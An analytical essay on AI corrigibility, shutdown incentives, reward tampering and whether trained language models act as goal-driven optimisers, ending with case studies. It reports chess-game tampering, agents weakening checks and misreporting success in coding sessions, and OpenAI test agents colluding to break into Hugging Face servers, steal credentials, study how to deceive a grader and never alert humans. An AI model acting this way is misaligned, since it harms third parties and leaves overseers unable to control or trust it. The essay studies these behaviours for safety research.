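Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the fault, and it preserves the programmers' control over any new agents it builds. The researchers studied a small part of this problem, which was whether a suitable utility function could make an agent respect a shutdown button.

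In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's utility comes from its normal goal. If they do, the agent gets a fixed utility r for shutting down. Suppose an ordinary first action is worth 10 if the programmers leave the button alone, and they will press it with probability 0.5. By deceiving them, the agent can reduce that probability to 0.1, but the deception lowers the value of carrying on to 9. The two expected utilities are

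- ordinary action: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5r
- deception: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1r

Deception is better if r is below 7.75. If a different manipulation raises the probability of a press to 0.9 for the same loss of utility, the agent prefers it when r is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will give up utility to avoid a press if r is too low, and to cause one if r is too high. An agent that wanted a press but couldn't reach the button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers would press it.

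Here r = 10 avoids both problems, but only while the normal goal remains worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 50 from carrying on, r is again too low. An adjustable reward could keep the agent equally well off whether or not the programmers press the button. Soares and colleagues examine one formula for this and find that the agent would not give up even a tiny amount of utility to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands, because the reward compensates it for the loss if they disobey.

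The formula also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent then expects 10, so it has an incentive to arrange its own shutdown.

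Shutting down is also hard to define. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and any subagents have actually shut down. If the agent is constructing a building, stopping every crane at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building safely might require parts of the system to run for days.

### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause a press. In rough terms:

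- *First Theorem:* an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will try to cause one.
- *Second Theorem:* agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- *Third Theorem:* agents patient enough to be useful will pay costs now to influence the button later, and more patient agents will pay more.

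For example, suppose an agent that prevents a press loses 1 unit of reward today and gains 10 units after 20 steps. If it discounts the future by 10% per step, it values the gain at about 1.2 and prevents the press. If it discounts by 20%, it values the gain at about 0.1 and allows the press, but it would also neglect most long projects that people might want it to finish.

The First Theorem has six conditions, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists and discusses.

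1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of the option it likes better.
4. Moving probability between options that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
5. It predicts its own later choices and plans accordingly.
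6. It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what happens as a result.

Thornley uses such conditions as a guide for designers, since an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of them. Designers would need to know whether they can train a useful agent to violate a given condition, and whether doing so would help. On a first look, Thornley finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. The theorems matter only for agents that can interfere with the button. People can shut down DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, whatever preferences it might have, because it can't stop them.

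Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could likewise change an AI agent's preferences, because the agent would learn from it that carrying on may end very badly. An agent that respects people's wishes would also distinguish defying a request from tampering with a button that nobody has mentioned. Such an agent violates condition 6. Thornley had argued that an aversion to manipulating the button would be difficult to train. Thorstad replies that this training is needed only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He also drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because an agent about to do something catastrophic might be right to encourage one.

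Both replies depend on what the agent cares about. If the grid system wants only a lower average, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that p is now close to 1. Complying is then worth almost nothing, so the request makes resistance more attractive. If the system cares about what the company wants, the same request is a good reason to stop. Neither Thornley's theorems nor the dog example establishes which kind of system training will produce. Thorstad is right that an imperfectly aligned system can still care enough to heed a clear warning of catastrophe.

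### Taking control of the reward

The instructing party's control over the reward signal creates a different problem. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. Suppose the electricity company sends its system a number between 0 and 1 every evening, rating its satisfaction. The system might conclude that its goal is a reliable supply, with the number as a measure of success, or that its goal is to receive a high number. As long as the company reports honestly, every evening's number fits both hypotheses.

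To tell the hypotheses apart, the system would have to interfere with the number. If it changes a 0.6 into a 1 on the way and receives a 1, the result fits the hypothesis that only the received number counts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the system has an incentive to take control of its own reward. Researchers call this wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes other ways to do this, such as altering the program that computes the reward or the human feedback that trains it. It compares them to experiments that directly stimulated the pleasure centre in rats' brains.

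Even a system that only sends itself high numbers has a reason to protect its supply of them, because people could restore the correct number or cut the power. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) described an agent that neutralises people as threats and gives itself maximal reward from then on. In an essay for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

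Their argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the reward signal itself.
4. Testing this hypothesis costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
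6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less than optimal opponent, including humanity, if winning is possible.

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* assigns a credence to each assumption and arrives at the figure in its title. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the fifth assumption fails for a system with only a few possible actions, but that internet access could give it many more.

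The third and fourth assumptions are more doubtful, and the example of the company's evening number shows how they interact. Suppose the system normally receives 0.8 and expects to run for 20 years, or about 7,300 evenings. If the number itself is the goal, successful tampering gains 0.2 an evening, or 1,460 in total. If the company catches the system and switches it off, it loses 0.8 an evening, or 5,840. If the system considers the two hypotheses equally likely, its expected gain from successful tampering is 730, so the test is worthwhile only if the risk of getting caught is below about 11%. If it thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that the number is the goal, the risk must be below about 1 in 4,000. A moderate bias towards the intended goal, combined with reasonable monitoring, could therefore stop the system from ever testing the alternative. A system that could tamper without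 anyone noticing would have much less reason to avoid doing so.

The argument also assumes that the system treats reward as evidence about its goal. A trained system may have acquired some other goal, like the game-playing agent that headed for the end of the level instead of the coin. Such a system could still be dangerous, but its goal would not specifically involve the reward signal.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that an agent should judge possible futures by the reward function it has now. It then gains nothing by replacing that function with one that always gives the maximum reward. But the argument of Soares and colleagues implies that an agent that judges the future by its present goal may also have a reason to stop the company from changing that goal.

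### The nearest unblocked strategy

After its trainers penalised killing the operator, the drone in Hamilton's story could still score more by escaping the operator's veto, so it attacked the communication tower. Suppose that, after subtracting the effort involved, destroying the tower scores 99, jamming the radio 97, misleading the operator into approving every strike 90, and obeying 70. If the trainers forbid attacks on the tower, the drone's best option is to jam the radio. If they also forbid jamming, its best option is to mislead the operator. Obeying becomes the best option only when every option that scores more than 70 has been ruled out, including any the trainers haven't thought of.

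Researchers call the option that remains after others are blocked the *nearest unblocked strategy*. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes how an optimiser may keep to its constraints at first but find a way round them once it has more optimisation power.

A better fix is to remove the gain that makes all these routes attractive. If the trainers deduct 20 points for every unapproved strike, destroying the three forbidden sites loses 30 points instead of gaining 30. Attacking the tower and jamming the radio then both score less than obeying. But misleading the operator still scores 90, because the operator approves those strikes.

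The trainers could also penalise deception, but Soares and colleagues doubt that would be enough. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would then look for ways to influence them that don't meet the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues object to running such a search at all, even if everyone expects it to fail. They say a toaster design that burns the bread shouldn't be fixed by adding a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil.

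Blocking routes can still be useful against a system that considers few plans or has limited means. Each block may leave it with an option that takes more effort or is less likely to work. If the best remaining way round the drone's operator took enough effort to lower its score to 65, obeying would be better at 70. The trainers therefore only have to make disobedience less rewarding than obedience, not impossible, but they can't calculate the score of a route they haven't imagined.

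## Whether trained language models are optimisers in the required sense

The argument so far concerns idealised systems that pursue one objective and use any means that serves it. Developers instead train a language model to predict text, then adjust it with examples and rewards until it follows instructions well. The argument applies to the resulting model only if it behaves enough like these idealised systems.

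### Degrees of goal-directedness

The strict definition of an optimiser from Hubinger and colleagues requires an internal search, which is hard to observe. The argument needs only behaviour. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, define goal-directedness by how a system acts and treat it as a matter of degree. A walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from a fall, for example, so it pursues its goal past some obstacles and not others. Three scales matter most here:

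- *Stability:* how long the system keeps the same goal, and in how many contexts.
- *Planning length:* how far ahead it chooses its actions.
- *Breadth:* how many kinds of means it considers.

The first premise, that stated goals leave things out, depends on none of these because it is about what people write down. The other premises depend on them to different degrees.

| Behaviour | Stability | Planning length | Breadth |
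|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a harmful shortcut (premise 2) | Within one task | A few steps | One means that the goal fails to rule out |
| Gathering resources (premise 3) | Until the resources pay off | At least as long | Means outside the task itself |
| Avoiding an interruption (premise 4) | Until the interruption has passed | A few steps | Actions that affect the people in charge |
| Obeying until it is strong enough to take control | Across many tasks and users | Months or years | Deception and force |

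The last row is much more demanding than the first. If a system has a 1% chance each day of dropping its goal for another, the chance that it still has the original goal after a year is less than 3%. If the daily chance is 0.1%, it has a 69% chance of keeping the goal for the year. The less stable system is unlikely to sustain a long conspiracy, but it could still disconnect a valley from the grid in an afternoon.

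### What rewards leave behind

A system could acquire a stable goal by adopting the reward itself. Alexander Turner, who proved the theorems about keeping options open, argued against this idea in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without the reward.

In Turner's account, a reward changes the network so that whatever led to the rewarded action becomes more likely in similar situations. Suppose people press a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but training has not strengthened any tendency to act to get the button pressed, because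 the robot has never earned a reward that way. If it now cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so could turn it into a system that only presses buttons.

Training favours agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this does not mean they seek it, just as evolution favoured genes that spread without producing people whose overriding aim is to spread their genes. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, which is why the agent in the mazes could have learned to reach doors or red things. Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms converge on reward-maximising behaviour, but Turner argues that the conditions these proofs require fail in the real world. For instance, an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

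His essay covers a family of training methods called model-free policy gradients, and he accepts that some theoretical agents would seek reward by construction. He therefore need not dispute what Cohen and colleagues concluded about their idealised agent, only that training will produce one like it. According to *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern disagrees even about real methods, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The person asking was still looking for proofs or experiments that would settle when this is so.

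Language models weaken one part of Turner's case, as he later acknowledged. The robot in his example has no information about rewards when training starts, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards before it receives any. It may therefore already produce thoughts about earning a high reward, which training can strengthen. In a follow-up essay, Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser.

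The follow-up also separates two behaviours that researchers call reward hacking. In the first, a system finds an unintended way to do well on the task, such as writing the expected answers into its code to pass a test, and in the second, it aims for the reward itself, such as by rewriting its reward function to give the maximum. Turner thinks that nearly everything observed so far is of the first kind. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards altering its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model rarely tampered, but weaker evidence about its motives, because a system can also choose ordinary actions for the sake of reward. Turner says that nobody has a reliable test for this. Even when a model writes "to get higher reward" in its reasoning, the phrase may only mean doing well.

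Turner's argument doesn't make premise 4 less of a concern. In a footnote to his first essay, he quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who says that a robot uninterested in reward would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change what the robot values.

Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the training objective no longer guides a system once training ends. But *Two Notions of a Goal* notes that some agents keep learning while they act. Such an agent's aims could still drift towards whatever produces the feedback.

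### Whether a crude optimiser would get far

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone would put a system with one narrow goal in charge of something important, even if training did produce one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately switch it off and redesign it. Organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done well at less critical work, so over-literal systems fail long before they have much power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training an agent on a single objective over a long period is notorious for causing misalignment, but they expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended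 situations.

This is a good reply to stories in which a machine misreads a request that any employee would understand. The electricity company would reject a system that disconnected the valley during its first trial. But a trial without a severe storm might miss the problem, because the system might disconnect the valley only when a storm made that the best option. A system might also behave well only while it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add further defences outside the system.

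Their filter also takes time, so each system will pass through fewer trials if companies adopt systems quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through research.

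Their prediction that such agents will be ineffective is partly testable, since an ineffective agent should make mistakes that serve no particular end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of language models. They gave a model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

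Bias is the part of the error that all attempts share, and variance is the part that differs between attempts. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose a coding task has four tests. One agent always passes the first three and fails the fourth, while another fails one test at random on each attempt. Both fail a quarter of the tests. The first agent's error is all bias, so its incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 0. The second passes each test 75% of the time, so its squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625, its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and its incoherence is 0.1875 / (0.0625 + 0.1875) = 0.75.

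The study covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, incoherence was higher when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar.

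Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they became less consistent or stayed about the same, and the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of several sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

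Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The measurements are careful, but they are hard to apply to catastrophic shortcuts for three reasons.

First, the tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers saw no meaningful flaw in how they were specified. The argument is about cases where the training objective is badly specified, and the researchers worry that in those cases, errors from the bad specification would come to dominate as capable models eliminate other errors. On the coding tasks, an agent that passed every test without repairing the software would have had an error of zero.

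Second, the measure compares attempts with each other and doesn't measure persistence within one attempt. Suppose 99 runs out of 100 do their job, while the other carries out a harmful plan with complete determination. If harm scores 1 and its absence scores 0, the squared bias is 0.01² = 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, so incoherence is 99% despite the harmful run's persistence.

The third obstacle is that the commercial models date from 2025, and developers have since worked hard to keep models on course for longer. In the study, averaging answers from several attempts already reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. The researchers point out that an agent acting in the world can seldom use this remedy, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

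### Why hard tasks may demand persistence

Hägele and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a language model to act as an optimiser unless its developers put considerable effort into making it one. Developers may have good commercial reasons to make that effort. Barnett and Gillen, who wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the most valuable tasks can't be done without an optimiser.

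They have in mind scientific work on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so people have to specify it by its outcome. Unexpected obstacles also come up. For example, the developers of a fusion rocket may find that the steel fails its tests and have to renegotiate with the supplier or find another. A system can't have memorised a response to every such problem, so it must be able to recognise which actions lead to success and make a new plan when the old one fails. If it has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal, it can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind.

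Barnett and Gillen express the idea of a goal about outcomes in terms of information. Let A be the system's early actions, S the later state of the world and G whether the goal has been achieved. The goal is about outcomes if

I(A; G | S) ≤ ε,

where I is mutual information and ε is a small number. In words, once you know how things turned out, knowing what the system did tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. A rule such as "always act kindly" works the other way round. Once you know what the system did, the later outcome tells you almost nothing more about whether it kept the rule.

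A system can have both goals and rules. Barnett and Gillen don't claim that a capable system must use any means necessary or optimise perfectly. They note that people often give up and have still reshaped the world. Like Soares and colleagues, they expect that a system searching hard for ways to reach an outcome will get round simple rules. They also argue that training on behaviour determines a system's goals and rules only imprecisely, so the system may lack a rule that its developers thought they had taught it.

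The argument makes a strong case that an AI system would persist through obstacles within a project. It is less clear that the system would treat a supervisor's refusal as just another obstacle, like a bad batch of steel. An engineer who goes to great lengths to find another supplier will usually accept a safety inspector's refusal. Training can reward a system for treating the two differently, but the system would have to do so reliably in situations the developers never anticipated. Barnett and Gillen's conclusion depends mainly on their claim that it won't.

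In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly argue that training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to behave as if it wants things, because wanting is an effective way to succeed.

A July 2026 report from OpenAI fits this. In it, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, and called its earlier models "less persistent". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, infers that training the model not to give up also taught it to push past its restrictions. That is plausible, but OpenAI's account concerns one model, and without a comparison between training methods nobody can tell how much the training contributed. The case also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's filter, because OpenAI's tests before deployment missed the behaviour, but the company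 noticed it during limited internal use and paused access.

### Many motives instead of one goal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these views in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He rejects both the idea that trained models can't do anything dangerous unprompted and the idea that training will inevitably make them seek power. He says the second relies on a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and derive everything they do from it. In his account, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike characters, or personas, from the text it first learns from, and later training mostly selects among these rather than installing a new goal from scratch. Later training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out a method from the goal alone.

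Amodei still considers the danger real. He writes that models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality without having reasoned that power would serve another goal. None of these cases requires the step from ordinary goals to power that premise 3 describes. Amodei disagrees that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but thinks it has a measurable chance of happening.

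He expects long-term coherence to increase as models take on longer tasks, which seems to conflict with the findings of Hägele and colleagues. Both can be right, because a better model may complete far more long tasks, which requires coherence, while its remaining failures become increasingly random. He worries about the few failures that aren't random, which the measure of incoherence would count as variance if they were rare.

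Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replied that the essay doesn't address the actual arguments of the people it criticises. He also objected that it considers only modest gains in capability, up to a "country of geniuses", and implicitly assumes that progress mostly stops there. A personality that restrains a model at one level of capability might not restrain a much more capable successor.

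In a LessWrong discussion entitled *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commenter calls the supposed hidden assumption "a carefully argued conclusion". The commenter's point is that a system with several goals can still act as if it had one. If the benefits of two goals level off at different rates, a powerful enough system will spend almost everything on the goal that levels off more slowly. Suppose a system divides its resources between x and y to maximise

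(1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − 1/(1 + y)).

Each term can rise to at most 1, but the second approaches that limit much more slowly. The system gives y about 6.1 of 10 units of resources, but about 986 of 1,000, which makes it look obsessed with y.

This reply is limited because, in the same calculation, the neglected goal still receives about 14 units, or 1.4% of the resources, which is enough to bring it to more than 99.99% of its maximum. If x stands for people's welfare, correctly specified, they do very well. The danger arises when the system's goals omit or misdescribe their welfare, which is premise 1 again. The calculation also assumes a system that maximises a sum, whereas Amodei doubts that trained models maximise anything so neatly.

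### What each view predicts

These views imply different behaviour from systems in experiments and in use. Turner has made a prediction that others can check. He expects that no one will show standard training producing a system that, in varied settings, chooses reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time and interferes with the reward signal to get it. The other predictions below follow from the arguments but are less exact.

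| View | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | Unintended ways of completing tasks, but very little tampering with rewards | A system like the one his prediction rules out |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Failures that come to light in trials or limited use, while they are still cheap to fix | Serious harm from behaviour that passed repeated trials |
| Hägele and colleagues | Failures on long tasks that differ from run to run | Long runs that keep failing in ways that serve the same wrong goal |
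| Barnett and Gillen | More capable systems that find ways round new obstacles, including restrictions | Systems that complete hard, novel research and reliably stop when told to |
| Amodei | Odd behaviour with many different causes, a little of it persistent and harmful | Harmful behaviour that nearly always comes from pursuing power for one goal |

A single shortcut is consistent with every row of this table. Researchers can learn more from what a system does when the shortcut is blocked, and from whether it does the same when they rerun the task or change its goal.

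## Shortcuts taken by real systems

When an AI system does something unwanted, it may have taken a shortcut, misread its instructions or made a mistake. An action is evidence for the argument only if it scores well on the stated goal, the people who set the goal would reject it, and the system chose it because it scores well. If a coding agent deletes a failing test by accident, its score may improve and its user may object, but the deletion isn't evidence for the argument because the agent didn't do it to raise its score.

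The system's reasons for taking a shortcut are the hardest part to establish. Researchers often read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and they can check whether its behaviour changes when the shortcut no longer gives an advantage. Neither method is conclusive. The written reasoning, for example, may leave out what drives the behaviour.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a famous boat-racing agent from about a decade ago that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Current agents can write and run programs, so they have many more ways to cheat than an agent that could only steer a boat.

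### Tests with no honest way to win

In 2025, the research group Palisade told language models to win against a much stronger chess engine and let them use the computer running the game. Some models tampered with the game instead of trying to play better. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted this in about 37% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not win.

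Winning by tampering satisfied the instruction, so this is a simple case of an underspecified goal. It is less clear that the models knew the researchers would object, since someone who read the task as a test of hacking skill might also tamper in good faith.

That excuse is weaker for ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks also from 2025. It uses ordinary tasks with automated tests changed to contradict the written specification. No program can satisfy both, so an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, and its pass rate is therefore its cheating rate. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions and on whether the agent could see the tests.

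Developers have since replaced all of these models. The tests also leave an agent no honest way to succeed, so we can't infer from them how often shortcuts occur in normal work.

### Ordinary coding sessions

In 2026, researchers searched 8,600 real coding sessions for *monitor evasion*, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, and for misreported success, in which it leads the user to think the work is more complete or better tested than it is. They found severe cases of each in about 2% of sessions. They called a case severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into a live product.

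In one session, a tool for interviewing the user broke and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a decision for each question and recorded them all as the user's. In another session, an agent had instructions to coordinate other agents and not to write code itself. When an automated check blocked it from making changes, it removed what triggered the check.

The 2% rate of monitor evasion is an average over very different sessions. Many had no check to evade. If only a quarter had one, for example, 2% of all sessions would be 8% of those in which evasion was possible. Nearly half of the severe cases came from one user, possibly because that user had set explicit review rules. A language model judged the sessions, and although the researchers compared its verdicts with their own, it could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered.

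It is also uncertain how many of these cases were shortcuts in the strict sense. No grader was scoring the sessions, and the agents often justified skipping a check as pragmatic, particularly when they considered the change minor. That suggests they were eager to finish, much like the OpenAI agents that weakened safety monitors in October 2026, and they needn't have been planning to obtain a score.

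### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. No human had told them to do this. In its technical report, OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

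Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The company had also switched off some of the usual safeguards because the tests were meant to measure how well the models could hack.

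#### The task and its grader

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use one specified vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a *flag*, to prove that it succeeded. The agents were told not to use any other route and that they would fail if they did.

Some of the tasks are impossible because there is no way into the program through the specified vulnerability. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its target programs, according to Wijk and colleagues. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved.

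OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a shared internal service for installing software. Other agents replied, and the service became a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board.

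OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Impossible tasks probably contributed by leaving agents with no legitimate option and by keeping them working longer, which gave them more time to find the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a correct flag was not enough, because the grader would also check that they had used the specified vulnerability. Many then spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the grader. They turned to Hugging Face largely because they hoped its private data would reveal how the grader worked.

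OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. An agent could have passed just by submitting the flag, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The incident therefore meets the first condition for a shortcut only according to what the agents believed. Unlike an idealised optimiser, which knows its objective, these agents were guessing at theirs. Someone who studied only the actual grader would have predicted quick and fairly harmless cheating. Making a grader stricter can apparently also backfire if agents respond by attacking the stricter check.

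#### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Most gave several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
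| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

AI agents sorted the reasons into these categories, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely. They estimate that about 60% of the agents they investigated were mainly interested in the grader, and about 30% in solutions or records. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, calling it a primary driver of the incident.

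The difference matters for the dispute about what training produces. An agent that steals a solution looks for an unintended way to do the task, whereas one that studies how to fool the grader aims more directly at the score. Turner expected ordinary training to produce a lot of the first behaviour and very little of the second. He might reply that most of these agents couldn't complete their tasks, so they never had to choose between doing the task and getting the score. His prediction also concerns systems that prefer the score in many settings, and this was only one.

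At least one agent considered tampering with the grading of its own task and explicitly weighed how this would affect its score. It estimated that tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of failing. It dropped the plan minutes before submitting its work.

### From passing a test to gathering access

As the group grew, some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks. OpenAI describes them as pursuing things that might be useful to the group in general, such as access, information and credentials. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

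The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had only a vague idea of what it would gain. It was looking for records of earlier attempts at its task, and reasoned that although another agent had already searched one dataset without success, anything it found could still help others. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often joined the attack without a clear account of how it would get them a passing result.

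The agents also divided up the work. One agent, which had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger computing budget, took over that agent's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others searched for credentials, built shared tools or kept track of who was using what. But agents also overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause, and in one case accidentally impersonated another agent.

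Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group learn about the grader, by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own task. Coordinators looked for recruits who had little budget left, or whose records the coordinators believed the grader would reject anyway. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed to end its run, reasoning that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero".

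We would not expect this from 1,200 systems that each maximise their own score. An agent that expects to fail loses little by sacrificing itself, but it gains nothing either. Wijk and colleagues found many agents that said they wanted to help their "peers", and hardly any that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate when it had official tools to do so, and believes that this training generalised to unauthorised collaboration.

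### Agents that objected

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, so they had not simply misunderstood what OpenAI wanted. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure).

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." Others set themselves narrower limits. One agent asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. An agent that had gained the ability to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines decided not to do so, but it kept using stolen credentials.

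Agents already in the group rarely refused. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Messages between agents may have weakened some agents' objections. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

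No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered reporting what was happening. They decided that it was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and did not look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead.

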